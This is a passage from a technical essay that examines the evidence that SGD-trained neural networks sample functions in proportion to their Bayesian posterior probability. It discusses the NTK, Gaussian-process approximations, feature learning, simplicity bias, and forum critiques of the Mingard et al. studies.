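where f_0 is the function that the untrained network computes. The bracket is the network's initial error on S, and the NTK determines how the correction of that error spreads to E.

Write T_Θ for Θ_ES Θ_SS⁻¹. Since f_0 is a random draw from the NNGP, the final outputs are Gaussian with

μ = T_Θ y

Σ = K_EE + T_Θ K_SS T_Θᵀ − T_Θ K_SE − K_ES T_Θᵀ

where ᵀ turns a table on its side. K describes the random start and Θ describes the learning. If Θ is a multiple of K, the multiple cancels and both formulas reduce to the noise-free NNGP posterior. Otherwise, with T_K = K_ES K_SS⁻¹, the covariance can be rearranged as

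Σ = Σ_posterior + (T_Θ − T_K) K_SS (T_Θ − T_K)ᵀ

The added term is never negative, and it is zero only when T_Θ and T_K are equal, in which case the means are also equal. The outputs of an infinitely wide network with all layers trained are therefore at least as spread out as those of the noise-free posterior.

Lee and colleagues conclude that this distribution is not the posterior of any probabilistic model, except possibly when the network's kernels are proportional, as they are when the units pass their signals on unchanged and there are no biases. Mingard and colleagues write that gradient descent provably samples from the Bayesian posterior in this regime, but the formulas support that claim only when the kernels match or when only the last layer is trained.

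For ReLU networks the two kernels can be quite different. The NTK follows its own layer-by-layer rule:

Θ^l(x, x′) = K^l(x, x′) + σ_w² Θ^(l−1)(x, x′) (π − θ)/(2π)

where θ is the same angle as in the rule for K, and Θ⁰ = K⁰. Take again two images with no bright pixels in common, in a network with two hidden layers, σ_w² = 2 and no biases. The NNGP gives their outputs a correlation of 0.494. The NTK is 0.686 for the pair and 3 for each image with itself, a ratio of 0.229. Correcting the output for one image therefore moves the other less than half as far as the correlation between the untrained outputs would suggest.

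A smaller mismatch between the kernels changes the probability of a label. Let the NNGP entries be 1 for each input with itself and 0.6 between them, as before, and let the corresponding NTK entries be 2 and 1. After training on one point labelled +1, the output at the test point has mean 1/2 = 0.5 and variance 1 + 0.25 − 0.6 = 0.65. The test point therefore gets the label +1 with probability 0.732, compared with 0.773 under the NNGP posterior.

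That small gap compounds because the probability of a function is roughly a product over all the inputs in E. If the same gap applied independently to 100 inputs, labeling all of them positive would be about 230 times more probable under the posterior than after training. In practice the gaps matter mainly on the few difficult images. If one method mislabels each of three images 30% of the time and the other 10%, a function that gets all three wrong is 27 times more probable under the first method.

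Lee and colleagues tested the theory by training 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 tanh units, on 128 examples. They measured the outputs at points on a line between two training inputs. The mean and spread of the outputs across the networks followed the NTK formulas throughout training. The NNGP posterior was similar to the distribution of the trained networks' outputs, but noticeably different. The researchers also found that the linear approximation gets worse as the training set grows and better as the layers widen. The digit networks had 80 times as many training examples and an eighth of the width, so the theory should describe them less well.

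### The NTK on the digits

Mingard and colleagues tested the NTK on the digits, using the fully connected network from their main experiment. They drew 10^7 samples each from the NTK's distribution and the GP posterior, and compared both sets with their million SGD runs.

| | NTK | GP | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 10^7 | 10^7 | 10^6 |
| Mean error on E | 1.69% | 1.61% | 1.88% |
| Probability on functions that the NTK also found | 100% | 77.5% | 65.8% |

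The average errors are close, and so are the probabilities of the shared functions. But the NTK missed many functions that both SGD and the GP found fairly often. About a third of the SGD runs ended at functions that never appeared among 10^7 NTK samples. This cannot be due to too few samples, because a function missing from 10^7 samples very probably has a probability below 3 × 10^−7.

The infinite-width theory is a poor explanation for the match between SGD and the posterior. If SGD resembled the posterior because wide networks train as the NTK predicts, it should resemble the NTK at least as closely. But the functions found in a million GP samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs, while those found in ten million NTK samples accounted for only 65.8%.

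The researchers did not explain the missing functions, but suggested that the infinitesimal learning rate in the NTK theory might be responsible. They also noted that the NTK strongly favours one function with two errors, which leaves little probability for the rest, but this does not explain why the probability is so concentrated. The covariance formula makes this concentration more puzzling, since it implies that the NTK's outputs are at least as spread out as the noise-free posterior's, and more spread should usually produce a wider variety of functions. The difference might come from means that lie further from the threshold, or from the noise variance in the GP calculation, which widens the posterior.

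### Basins of attraction

Mingard and colleagues offer an argument about volume for the networks they trained. P_B(f|S) depends on the size of the region of weight space that computes f, and P_OPT(f|S) depends on the size of f's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training leads to f. If a function fills a large region, training should easily reach it from many starting points. If the regions differ in size by many orders of magnitude, the optimiser would need a very strong bias to reverse their order.

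Chemists and physicists use similar reasoning about energy landscapes, and Wu and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2017. They measured the curvature of the loss around the final weights and found that it tracked generalisation across datasets with different amounts of label corruption, for plain gradient descent as well as SGD. They inferred that solutions that generalise well have much larger basins. However, curvature near one solution is an uncertain guide to the volume of a whole region. Dinh and colleagues showed in the same year that, for ReLU networks, one can arbitrarily change several standard measures of flatness without changing the function.

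The main difficulty with the volume argument is that the basins are much larger than the regions they lead to. For the digits, the chance that a random network fits S is roughly 10^−800, so all the regions that fit S together fill about that fraction of weight space. The basins together fill nearly all of it, apart from the starting points of runs that fail. On average, a basin is about 10^800 times larger than its region. For P_OPT and P_B to agree within a factor of ten, this ratio has to be the same within a factor of ten for hundreds of functions.

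In a linear model trained to convergence on the MSE loss, the sample-then-optimise theorem guarantees that the enlargement is the same for every function. No comparable result is known for the digit networks.

The argument is stronger for functions whose posterior probabilities differ most. Functions with few errors and functions with many differ in probability by hundreds of orders of magnitude, which uneven enlargement is unlikely to cancel. But the argument gives little reason to expect close agreement among the common functions, whose probabilities span about five orders of magnitude. The weaker match with corrupted labels fits the argument, but it would also fit almost any account in which the optimiser has its own bias.

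### The arrival of the frequent

Gradient descent with a little uniform random noise eventually samples from a distribution that can be equivalent to a Bayesian posterior. However, the noise in SGD is not uniform, and reaching that distribution may take too long to be practical. Mingard and colleagues think evolution may be a better analogy, because their runs stop at the first epoch without training errors, so the result depends on which solution training reaches first.

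Schaper and Louis (2014) studied this kind of search in *The Arrival of the Frequent*. (Ard Louis also co-wrote the 2020 study.) The 2014 paper's main example is RNA, a chain of four kinds of chemical letters that folds into a shape. Many sequences fold into the same shape, and some shapes have far more sequences than others. For chains of 20 letters, the most common shape has about 10^10 times as many sequences as the rarest, according to *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*.

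Schaper and Louis simulated populences in which every individual began with the same shape, let the sequences mutate at random, and recorded how many generations passed before each of the other shapes first appeared. The median time was inversely proportional to how often mutations from the current shape produced the new one, and that rate roughly followed the new shape's overall frequency. They estimated that these times span about ten orders of magnitude. In another simulation, two shapes were both fitter than the starting shape. The more common one often took over the population even when the rarer one was much fitter, because the rarer one tended to appear too late or not at all.

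In this analogy, sequences correspond to weights and shapes correspond to functions. If training works similarly, it should reach functions in rough proportion to their frequency among random networks, without having to explore weight space evenly. Some evidence suggests that the effect occurs outside simulations. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* reports that picking sequences at random predicts the frequencies of shapes in natural RNA very well, even though this method ignores natural selection.

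The effect is only approximate even for RNA. Some shapes that are common overall cannot arise by a single mutation from the starting shape, and some of these never appeared in the simulations. Discovery times varied by a factor of about ten among shapes that mutations produced about equally often.

Training also differs from evolution in an important way, because the training labels determine the direction in which each gradient step moves the weights. An evolving population instead samples neighbouring sequences through random mutation, so it finds common shapes more often. Gradient descent could therefore reach a rare function that random search would almost never find, and the RNA simulations cannot show how often that happens. Mingard and colleagues call the analogy intriguing and say it needs further exploration.

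## Is the Gaussian process a fair stand-in for a real network's posterior?

The networks that Mingard and colleagues train on the digits have 1,024 units in each hidden layer, but the posterior probabilities they compare with training come from a Gaussian process (GP), which describes an infinitely wide network. They cite earlier evidence that the GP accurately approximates the prior of finite networks.

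A GP that closely matches a network's prior may still match its posterior poorly. The posterior keeps only the random networks that fit S, roughly one in 10^800 for the digits. Wide networks resemble a GP because of the central limit theorem, which is reliable for typical draws but much less so for extremely unusual ones. A difference too small to notice among ordinary random networks could therefore be large among the few that label 10,000 digits correctly.

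Errors in the GP approximation could mislead in either direction. SGD might closely match the network's real posterior but disagree with the GP, or it might differ from the real posterior but happen to agree with the GP.

### What infinite width leaves out

A finite network usually changes its internal representation of the inputs as it trains, which researchers call feature learning. Mingard, Rees and colleagues give one definition in the supplement to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Take the signals that layer l produces for two inputs, x_i and x_j, and average their product over the random weights:

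E_θ[f_l(x_i) f_l(x_j)]

If training leaves these averages unchanged, the network has learned no features. They stay fixed in the infinite-width limits behind the NNGP and the NTK but change in finite networks, and this change allows a network trained on one task to be useful for another.

The supplement notes that finite Bayesian networks learn features, as SGD-trained networks do, and a small example shows why. Suppose half of all random hidden layers give two training images, A and B, outputs with a correlation of 0.9, and the other half give them a correlation of 0.1. If both images have the label 1, a random network of the first kind gets both right with probability 0.428, and one of the second kind with probability 0.266. Therefore, 62% of the random networks that fit both labels are of the first kind. If the images have opposite labels, 23% are.

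The average correlation between A and B is 0.5 across all the random networks. Among those that fit the data, it is 0.59 if the two labels agree and 0.29 if they differ, so selecting networks by fit changes the typical representation without any training. In an infinitely wide network, every draw of the hidden layers gives the same correlation, so this selection doesn't change it.

In a layer of 1,024 units, the correlation varies between draws by only about 1/√1024, or 3%. But the training set has 10,000 labeled digits, and a slight advantage on each label multiplies across all of them. So whether a layer is wide enough probably depends on the number of training examples. Mingard and colleagues' layers were wide relative to the 784 pixels of a digit, but each had only about one unit for every ten training images.

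The GP's fixed features are a disadvantage when the labels depend on a small part of the input. Suppose each image has 784 pixels, each −1 or 1, and the label depends only on the centre pixel. Two images that differ only there have a correlation of 0.997, and a random ReLU network with two hidden layers and no biases gives them different labels about 2% of the time. The GP can still learn the task from enough examples, but the two images remain nearly identical under its kernel. Training a finite network can strengthen the weights on the centre pixel and separate them.

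In the infinitely wide version of the plain convolutional network from the clothing experiments, sharing one filter across all positions makes no difference. Sharing should help, because a sleeve looks much the same wherever it appears. However, it affects only the covariances between different positions, and these drop out of the kernel because the next layer multiplies the signal from each position by its own independent weight. The GP is therefore the same as for a network with a separate filter at each position. Pooling combines neighbouring positions before those weights apply, so it restores some of the missing covariances. In a finite network, a training update prompted by one part of an image changes the filter everywhere, with or without pooling.

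### Sampling a small network's posterior directly

One experiment in the 2020 study checks the posterior without a GP. Mingard and colleagues sampled the seven-input network's weights at random 10^10 times. For each target function, they kept the draws that labelled the 32 training inputs correctly and counted the functions these networks computed on all 128 inputs. This method applies the definition of P_B directly, and its only error comes from counting, so they treated it as the gold standard.

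The method works only because the prior is so uneven. If random networks produced every function equally often, a draw would fit 32 labels with probability 2^−32, and 10^10 draws would yield about two fits. A target function with a prior probability of 10^−6 would alone account for about 10,000 fits in the same number of draws.

They tried seven targets of varying complexity and compared three other estimates with the direct counts.

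| Estimate | What differs from direct sampling | Agreement with the direct counts |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained with CE | Training replaces random sampling | Same order of magnitude for every target; the most likely functions come up about twice as often |
| GP with EP | Infinite width, plus the EP approximation | Close for the simplest targets; far too low for complex ones |
| GP with the exact MSE posterior | Infinite width, plus a Gaussian likelihood | Reasonable correlation |

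For the most complex targets, EP's approximate posterior never produced any function more than once. The other GP estimate uses the same infinite-width prior and did reasonably well, so the problem seems to be EP rather than the width. Mingard and colleagues similarly suggest that with the CE loss the true posterior may match the trained networks much more closely than the EP-based graphs show.

They set σ_w and σ_b to 1, where Valle Pérez and colleagues had found that trained networks matched GP estimates less well. Judging by the direct counts, some of that mismatch may have come from the estimates, although the two studies also differ in other ways.

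This is good evidence that training can match a real network's posterior to within a small factor. It is weaker evidence that the GP is adequate for the larger experiments, because the toy network was much wider relative to its training set. It had 40 units per layer for 32 training examples, while the digit network had about a tenth of a unit per example and the film-review network had 256 LSTM outputs for 45,000 reviews. If the number of examples per unit determines how much a Bayesian network's features adapt, the GP should approximate the posterior best for the toy network.

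The choice of targets also helps agreement, because random networks produce each of them fairly often. Such functions dominate the posterior, and the volume argument predicts the best match when a few functions dominate. Mingard and colleagues call the system a small toy model and do not establish how large EP's errors are in more realistic systems.

### Changing the prior and predicting the outcome

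In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, January 2025), the same group tested the prior by altering it. In ReLU networks, the preference for simple functions barely changes with the spread of the weights. Researchers therefore couldn't weaken that preference to see whether generalisation suffered, and some other property of the network might have been responsible for the generalisation.

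Networks with tanh units made the test possible. As the parameter σ_w, which sets the spread of the random weights, increases, such networks enter a "chaotic" regime in which the signals for different inputs become less and less alike from layer to layer. Mingard, Rees and colleagues work out the extreme case for an infinitely wide network. As both the depth and σ_w go to infinity, the kernel between any two different inputs goes to zero. The outputs for m inputs are then independent, each label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and every function has the same prior:

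P(f) = 2^−m

The researchers drew 10^8 random weight settings for networks with seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 tanh units, with values of σ_w from 1 to 8. They measured the complexity K of each function by how far Lempel-Ziv compression could shorten its table of 128 outputs. The number of functions grows roughly as 2^K, so nearly all functions are complex. At σ_w = 1, the probability of an individual function fell roughly as 2^−K, which cancelled this growth, so random networks produced simple and complex functions about equally often.

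A slightly weaker bias toward simple functions has a large effect. If each function's probability fell as 2^−0.8K, the total probability of functions at a given complexity would grow as 2^0.2K, so functions 100 bits more complex would together be about a million times more probable. At σ_w = 8, the researchers estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function, but random networks overwhelmingly produced complex ones.

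The trained networks followed these priors. When trained on 64 of the 128 inputs, networks with σ_w = 8 made significantly more errors on simple targets than networks with σ_w = 1. They usually learned functions more complex than the target, whereas the σ_w = 1 networks usually learned simpler ones. Both did badly on very complex targets. In another experiment with 100 training inputs, 10,000 samples at σ_w = 1 included no solution with a complexity above about 70, and 10,000 at σ_w = 8 included none below it.

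To turn this into a prediction, the researchers averaged Bayes' rule over all training sets of size m. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs gets through a random training set without an error with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. Grouping functions by complexity gives

P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × ⟨(1 − ε(K))^m⟩

where the angle brackets average over the five most accurate functions of complexity K. P(K) comes from random networks and involves no data. The second factor depends on the target and involves no network. The researchers multiplied the two and compared the result with what 1,000 training runs produced, each with its own random start and training set, for three targets, several training-set sizes and both values of σ_w.

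The prediction captured the main trends in all these cases, and averaging over one function or 50 instead of five changed little. The prediction uses neither a GP nor EP, since its prior comes from sampling the finite network's weights, so it is a second sign that a network's bias before training shapes what training finds.

The formula is rough because it treats the training examples as independent draws, although the training inputs are all distinct. When S contains 64 of the 128 inputs, a function with ten wrong answers gets every example in S right with probability 0.0007, while the formula gives 0.0055. The researchers claim only that the estimate scales in the same way as the true posterior.

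Another problem with the design is that σ_w sets both the spread of the weights in the prior and the size of the weights from which training begins, so changing it alters the optimiser's path as well as the prior. Large starting weights could hurt generalisation through the path alone. The close match with the predictions makes the prior the more natural explanation, but Mingard found that the results of training and posterior sampling on digits differed greatly at σ_w = 5. Grouping functions by complexity may hide such differences.

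For images, the researchers could show only the general pattern, because they could not calculate the likelihood for these larger systems and so had no predicted posterior to compare with training. Tanh networks with larger σ_w or more layers generalised worse on the digits and on CIFAR-10. On the digits, the random networks also produced more complex functions as σ_w rose.

The same paper found similar distributions over complexity for a small trained network and the infinite-width GP posterior. It argues from this that width is not an important factor in why networks generalise at all, though it can matter for how well they generalise. The evidence supports this argument for seven-bit functions grouped by complexity. It doesn't show whether the GP gives each function on a hundred digits the right probability, which is a more demanding test.

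### What similar accuracy leaves open

Before the 2020 study, most comparisons between trained networks and Bayesian ones measured accuracy. Mingard and colleagues report that Lee and colleagues (2017) and Novak and colleagues (2018) found that GPs and trained networks generalised about equally well on standard datasets such as CIFAR-10. Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found larger differences when they approximated the posterior of finite networks with random draws (Monte Carlo sampling). This might be because a finite network's posterior differs from the GP's, or because the Monte Carlo samples were not accurate enough.

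GPs and trained networks resemble each other in more than average accuracy. Mingard, Rees and colleagues point out that the error of both falls in similar ways as the training set grows, and that convolutional GPs do better than fully connected GPs on the classic image datasets, as is also true of the trained networks. This makes it less likely that the matching accuracies are a coincidence.

Even so, accuracy is a poor test of whether SGD samples from the posterior. One reason is that a trained network corresponds to a single sample, whereas a Bayesian classifier normally averages over the posterior and GP regression is normally scored on the posterior mean. On the digits, the GP's samples had an average error of 1.61%. The mean output for an image has the same sign as most of the samples, so classifying by the mean fails only on images that most samples mislabel. There seems to be one such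 image in E, which would give an error of 1%. SGD's error of 1.88% looks close to the average error of single samples and nearly double the error from classifying by the mean.

The other reason is that many different distributions over functions have the same average error. The average depends only on the sum of the error rates on individual images, while the probability of a function depends on each rate separately. Suppose two methods make mistakes on the same five difficult images, at these rates:

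| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Method B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 |

On a test set of 100 images, both methods have an error of 2%. If mistakes are independent, the function that gets only image 1 wrong has probability 0.227 under method A and 0.0028 under method B, a ratio of 81.

Real comparisons show the same thing. On the digits, the NTK came close to SGD's average error but missed many of the functions SGD found. In Mingard's CIFAR-10 experiment, the GP and the trained network had similar accuracy but very different error rates on two of the images.

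Similar function frequencies do guarantee similar accuracy. If two methods disagree about only 1% of the total probability, their average errors can differ by at most one percentage point. A large gap in accuracy therefore rules out similar frequencies.

### Monte Carlo sampling for finite networks

Drawing random weights until some fit 10,000 digits is hopeless, but other methods can sample a finite network's posterior without assuming infinite width. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats a setting of the weights as the position of a particle in a landscape where probable settings lie low. The method gives the particle a random push, follows its motion using the gradient, and then accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that corrects for errors in the simulated motion. Repeating this yields samples whose distribution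 converges to the posterior. The method requires only the gradient and the posterior density up to a constant factor, so there is no need to calculate P(S).

*Looking at the posterior* (2022) describes such methods as the most accurate approximations available. It reports that researchers have applied them, with intensive computation, to convolutional networks as large as a 20-layer ResNet, an image classifier with shortcut connections between its layers. This ResNet is much deeper than any network in the 2020 study.

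Using these samples to check P_B function by function would still be difficult. The 0–1 likelihood is piecewise constant, so its gradient contains no information about the training labels. The sampler needs a smooth likelihood, such as one based on the MSE or CE loss, and that changes the posterior. Counting how often each function appears would also take a lot of computation. Each step needs the gradient over the whole training set, so a million samples of 1,000 steps each would take a billion passes through S. A few hundred samples would be enough to estimate the network's accuracy and its error rate on the hardest images, but not the frequency of a function that turns up once in 10,000 draws.

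Using a deep ensemble to approximate the posterior would take less compute, but it would make the comparison with SGD circular. *Looking at the posterior* uses this method, which trains a set of networks separately from different random starts. That is the same procedure as the training runs that Mingard and colleagues count. They suggest that their results further justify using ensembles to measure uncertainty, so agreement between an ensemble and SGD cannot be evidence for those results. They propose advanced Monte Carlo sampling to cross-check the GP estimates.

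### Does feature learning change the answer?

Mingard, Rees and colleagues accept that infinitely wide networks learn no features and that this can matter in practice, but they argue that it is unlikely to affect the basic explanation of generalisation. GPs and kernel methods can memorise random labels, as networks can, yet they generalise nearly as well as networks on the standard tasks. Something other than feature learning must therefore be enough to avoid overfitting, and a GP's good performance cannot depend on how SGD is tuned.

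The argument is persuasive for GPs, but applying it to trained networks assumes that they generalise for the same reason, and a network could instead reach similar accuracy by learning features. The function-level match on the digits supports the assumption for that task, since a different mechanism would be unlikely to favour the same few tens of functions. The support is weaker on CIFAR-10, where Mingard attributed the poorer match to features the network learned during training. There is no such support on tasks where kernel methods do badly and trained networks do well, because a GP that generalises badly cannot explain why the network generalises well.

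Mingard, Rees and colleagues give the optimiser a larger role in the published version of *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* than they did in the 2023 preprint. In the preprint, they wrote that their methods were unlikely to explain how feature learning improves generalisation. They attributed recent progress in models such as GPT-4 to biases "well beyond just simplicity", without saying where those biases come from. In the published version, they call these biases "optimizer-induced". They also say that SGD probably makes feature learning possible, and that feature learning is likely to help explain why neural networks outperform other methods on large datasets. They report no experiments on models such as GPT-4, so their view of those models is an informed opinion, but it comes from researchers whose own results favour the prior.

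## What can agreement on a hundred held-out inputs show?

The main graph compares hundreds of functions, but each function is only a pattern of mistakes on the same 100 digits. Mingard and colleagues found that networks mislabel different digits almost independently, so a function's frequency can be approximated from the error rates of the 100 individual images, most of which are tiny. Two learners with similar error rates on a few difficult images will therefore produce many of the same functions at similar frequencies.

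### Many functions from a few error rates

Suppose E contains three difficult digits and every network labels the other 97 correctly. Learner A mislabels the difficult digits in 40%, 20% and 5% of its runs, and learner B in 35%, 25% and 4%. If the mistakes are independent, A labels all of E correctly with probability 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.456. The probabilities of the other seven functions can be calculated in the same way.

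| Digits mislabelled | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.456 | 0.468 |
| Only the first | 0.304 | 0.252 |
| Only the second | 0.114 | 0.156 |
| First and second | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| Only the third | 0.024 | 0.0195 |
| First and third | 0.016 | 0.0105 |
| Second and third | 0.006 | 0.0065 |
| All three | 0.004 | 0.0035 |

On a logarithmic graph, these eight points would lie along the diagonal over two orders of magnitude, each within a factor of 1.6 of it. But all eight come from only three pairs of similar numbers. Ten difficult images would likewise give 1,024 points from ten pairs.

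The real digits behave much like this, and the formula for the posterior covariance suggests why. It subtracts from the prior covariance whatever the training points account for. Two test digits that resemble each other probably also resemble many of the 10,000 training digits, so little covariance between them would remain.

Independence also helps to explain why a function's posterior probability falls so steeply as its errors increase. If a learner makes μ mistakes on average and the mistakes are independent, then

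P(more than k mistakes) ≤ exp(−k(ln(k/μ) − 1) − μ)

For the GP's average of 1.61 mistakes, the chance of more than ten is at most about 0.005%. This bound depends only on the average and the independence of the mistakes, so it would hold for any classifier that shared them. The steep fall in probability therefore follows mostly from the posterior's low average error and is not separate evidence about its bias.

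Unlike the error rates alone, the graphs also test whether mistakes occur together. Suppose a learner mislabels each of two digits in 20% of runs. If the mistakes are independent, it gets both wrong in 4% of runs. If one faulty feature causes both mistakes, it gets both wrong in 20%. The error rates are the same in both cases, but the probability of the function with both mistakes differs by a factor of five. SGD and the GP both made nearly independent mistakes, so they are alike in this respect too, although many other learners might be as well.

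### How much of the match is just accuracy?

Mingard and colleagues judge how close the match is relative to the average function's probability, which is about 10^−30. But any accurate classifier would favour functions far more probable than average. The table below compares three learners by the geometric mean probability of the functions each produces over many runs.

| Learner | Probability of a typical function |
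|---|---|
| Labels the 100 digits by coin flips | 8 × 10^−31 |
| Makes 1.61 mistakes on average, equally often on every digit | 3 × 10^−4 |
| GP posterior, if 30 functions hold 90% of its probability | at least 0.017 |

The coin flips and the posterior differ by about 28 orders of magnitude. Between 26 and 27 of these come from labelling more than 98% of the digits correctly, and less than two from the posterior concentrating its mistakes on particular digits.

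The 26 orders of magnitude still matter, because the volume account has to explain why a random network that fits S labels new digits correctly at all. The posterior's 1.61% error is direct evidence that such a network does, without any need to count functions. The counts matter for a further claim, that training ends at particular functions about as often as the posterior would produce them, and only the last two orders of magnitude can really test it.

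The commenter interstice made a related objection under *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a 2021 post that explains the work to AI alignment researchers. Interstice was not surprised that the two distributions were similar, since the researchers compared them on test points from the data distribution that both methods had learned to fit. This is a fair point about the shared accuracy, but it doesn't by itself explain why both methods should get the same few digits wrong at similar rates.

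### The missing control

Both methods may mislabel the same digits because those digits are hard to read. A 4 that looks like a 9 could mislead almost any classifier. Both methods also learn from the same S, so if S contains few digits written in a certain style, both may fail on that style. We would learn little about neural networks in particular from agreement that arose in either of these ways.

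A control experiment could settle this. It would need a classifier that is unrelated to neural networks, makes about 2% errors on these digits, and varies from run to run. A random forest might do, since it combines many decision trees, each grown from a random selection of the examples and pixels. One would train 100,000 forests on the same S, record how each one labels E, and plot the frequency of each labeling against the GP posterior. If the forests landed as close to the diagonal as SGD did, the agreement would mainly reflect how difficult each digit is. If they missed many functions that SGD and the GP share, the match would be specific to the network. Mingard and colleagues do not report such a control.

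A version of this test that needs less new computation would reuse the paper's existing networks and posteriors. The paper trains a fully connected network and two convolutional networks on the clothing data, and computes a posterior for each. If training amounts to sampling from a network's posterior, each trained network should match its own posterior better than it matches the other two. One result points this way, because adding max-pooling made the same one-error function more common both in training and under the posterior. But the paper does not compare one architecture's trained networks with another's posterior.

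The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the closest thing to a control in the study. Its average error was close to the GP's, but it missed many functions that SGD and the GP both found. A learner can therefore have similar accuracy to the GP without finding the same functions, which makes the agreement between SGD and the GP more impressive. The NTK is only a partial control, though, because it concentrated on one function for unexplained reasons, and an ordinary classifier might not.

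### What a factor of ten can hide

Two learners can match to within a factor of ten and still disagree widely about a single image. Suppose the posterior mislabels the hardest digit 60% of the time and another learner mislabels it 10% of the time, with identical rates on all the other digits. Every function that includes this mistake would be one-sixth as likely under the second learner, and every function without it would be 2.25 times as likely. All the points would lie within a factor of ten of the diagonal. Yet the two learners would distribute half of the total probability differently, and their average errors would differ by half a percentage point.

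In the main experiment, the average errors of SGD and the GP differed by only 0.27 points, so the two did not disagree as badly as in this example. The example matters more for the cross-entropy experiments, where the points lie further from the diagonal and the researchers had no independent posterior sample for comparison.

In the forum discussion of the paper, one commenter complained that many of the graphs diverged a lot from equality and came with no statistical measure of fit. The commenter argued that ruling out SGD as a source of bias would require showing that little bias remains after accounting for the posterior. After hearing from Mingard and making a rough estimate, the commenter accepted that the posterior was the main factor, but thought the evidence too imprecise to exclude a small contribution from SGD.

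The size of E also affects how close the match appears. Suppose one digit in every hundred has an error rate of 0.4 under training and 0.2 under the posterior, and all other error rates are identical. On 100 digits, no function's probability differs by more than a factor of two. On 10,000 digits, 100 of which have this difference, a typical function produced by training would be about 35,000 times less probable under the posterior. The average error would differ by 0.2 percentage points in both cases. Agreement "within a factor of ten" on 100 digits would therefore probably not hold on a larger set, even if the two learners were just as similar.

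Mingard and colleagues suggest estimating the highest probabilities on larger sets by multiplying probabilities from smaller ones. If mistakes on different images are independent, it would be simpler to compare the error rates on each image directly. For a digit that networks mislabel half the time, a thousand training runs give the error rate to within about 1.6 percentage points, and the same runs would do this for 10,000 digits as easily as for 100. This comparison could not detect linked mistakes.

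### Inputs unlike the training data

The digits in E and S come from the same collection, so the counts provide no direct evidence about how the two kinds of network would label photographs, rotated digits or random noise.

The test set E does not have to come from the same source as the training data. Joar Skalse, replying to critics under the forum account logical lunatic, stressed that the test set is used only to sort functions into groups, so one could use images that have no correct label. If the networks' predictions were uncertain for many of the images, counting whole functions would become harder, but one could still compare how often each image gets the label 1.

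The two methods must treat one group of weights the same way, even on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose some pixels at the edge of the picture are black, with the value 0, in every training digit. The gradient for a weight attached to such a pixel is always zero, so training leaves the weight at its random starting value. The training labels also give no information about that weight, so its posterior distribution is the same as its prior. If those pixels are bright in a new image, these weights affect the signal in the same random way in both cases, though the rest of the network may still respond to that signal differently.

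Skalse also gives an example of how much the choice of inputs matters. The identity function, which copies a string of bits to the output, is very simple, but a fully connected network has difficulty learning it. If the training examples are all odd numbers written in binary, the network won't reliably copy even numbers, and a test set of only odd numbers would never reveal the failure.

Unusual mistakes could provide a better test than correct labels on digits. The task itself explains much of the agreement between two learners when both are right, but a shared bias is a more likely explanation when they make the same unusual mistake on inputs neither has seen.

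### The dispute over complexity

Mingard and colleagues explain the posterior's accuracy partly by its preference for simple functions. Several forum readers objected to the researchers' measures of simplicity. The most detailed criticism came from the commenter nostalgebraist, who did not accept the measures or the idea that results on small sets of discrete inputs carry over to real tasks.

Real networks usually take lists of continuous numbers as inputs, and the distances between inputs matter. A sensible classifier will nearly always give two nearly identical pictures the same label. A table of outputs for a finite set of inputs doesn't record which inputs are close together. For example, the function that returns the seven-bit network's first input bit gives 64 zeros and 64 ones, so a measure based only on the proportion of ones, such as Shannon entropy, gives it the same score as 64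 ones placed at random. Lempel-Ziv compression gives it a lower complexity score, because the table in its usual order is a run of zeros followed by a run of ones. But if the inputs are listed in a scrambled order, the table for the same function looks random and hardly compresses.

Skalse, replying again as logical lunatic, conceded that discrete measures do not capture everything that matters about a network's complexity, but considered them informative. Skalse argued that most complexity measures rank most objects similarly, so a pattern that appears under several of them will probably also appear under the ideal one. The researchers also have to divide functions into a finite number of groups to estimate probabilities by sampling, and Skalse invited the critic to suggest an alternative.

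Nostalgebraist answered that different measures may well agree about the same object, but that turning continuous inputs into a finite list changes the object. If we cut a bell curve into narrow slices and move some of them 100 million units away, the standard measure of information stays the same because it ignores distance. But anyone who wants to transmit values from the distribution approximately must now take much more care, because confusing two slices could cause an error of 100 million.

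The critic is right that agreement among discrete measures does not settle the matter. But the objection doesn't affect the match between training and the posterior, because the frequencies don't depend on any measure of complexity. It is also weaker for the digit experiment than for the seven-bit one, because the critical sample ratio used on digits depends on whether a small change to an image can change its label, and so takes distance into account. The objection does apply to the inference that, because random seven-bit networks tend to compute functions with compressible tables, random image classifiers tend to compute functions that generalise.

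Another complaint was about the term Kolmogorov complexity, which means the length of the shortest program that computes a function. A commenter named John, in the discussion of *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, called the term extremely misleading because the experiments measure only certain ways of compressing a function. Mingard agreed that it was not the best measure, but gave as the reason for using it the Levin bound, a theorem that limits how probable a complex function can be. Versions of the bound had described the relationship between probability and complexity quite accurately for several practical measures.

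The Levin bound implies that functions with a large share of weight space are simple, but not that every simple function has a large share. Mingard and Skalse both accept this, and give the identity function as an example of a simple function with a small share. Mingard adds that if optimisers find functions in proportion to their share of weight space, this would explain why trained networks struggle to learn the identity function. A preference for simplicity alone would wrongly predict that training succeeds here, while the volume account predicts that it fails.

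Whether a preference for simplicity helps also depends on the task. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, 2025) reports that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is close to optimal for image classification but that other biases are sometimes preferable. Most of the evidence from Mingard and colleagues comes from image classification, where this kind of prior works best. On a task that needs a different bias, the posterior could generalise badly, which would make it much easier to see whether SGD training does better.

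### Longer training and larger tasks

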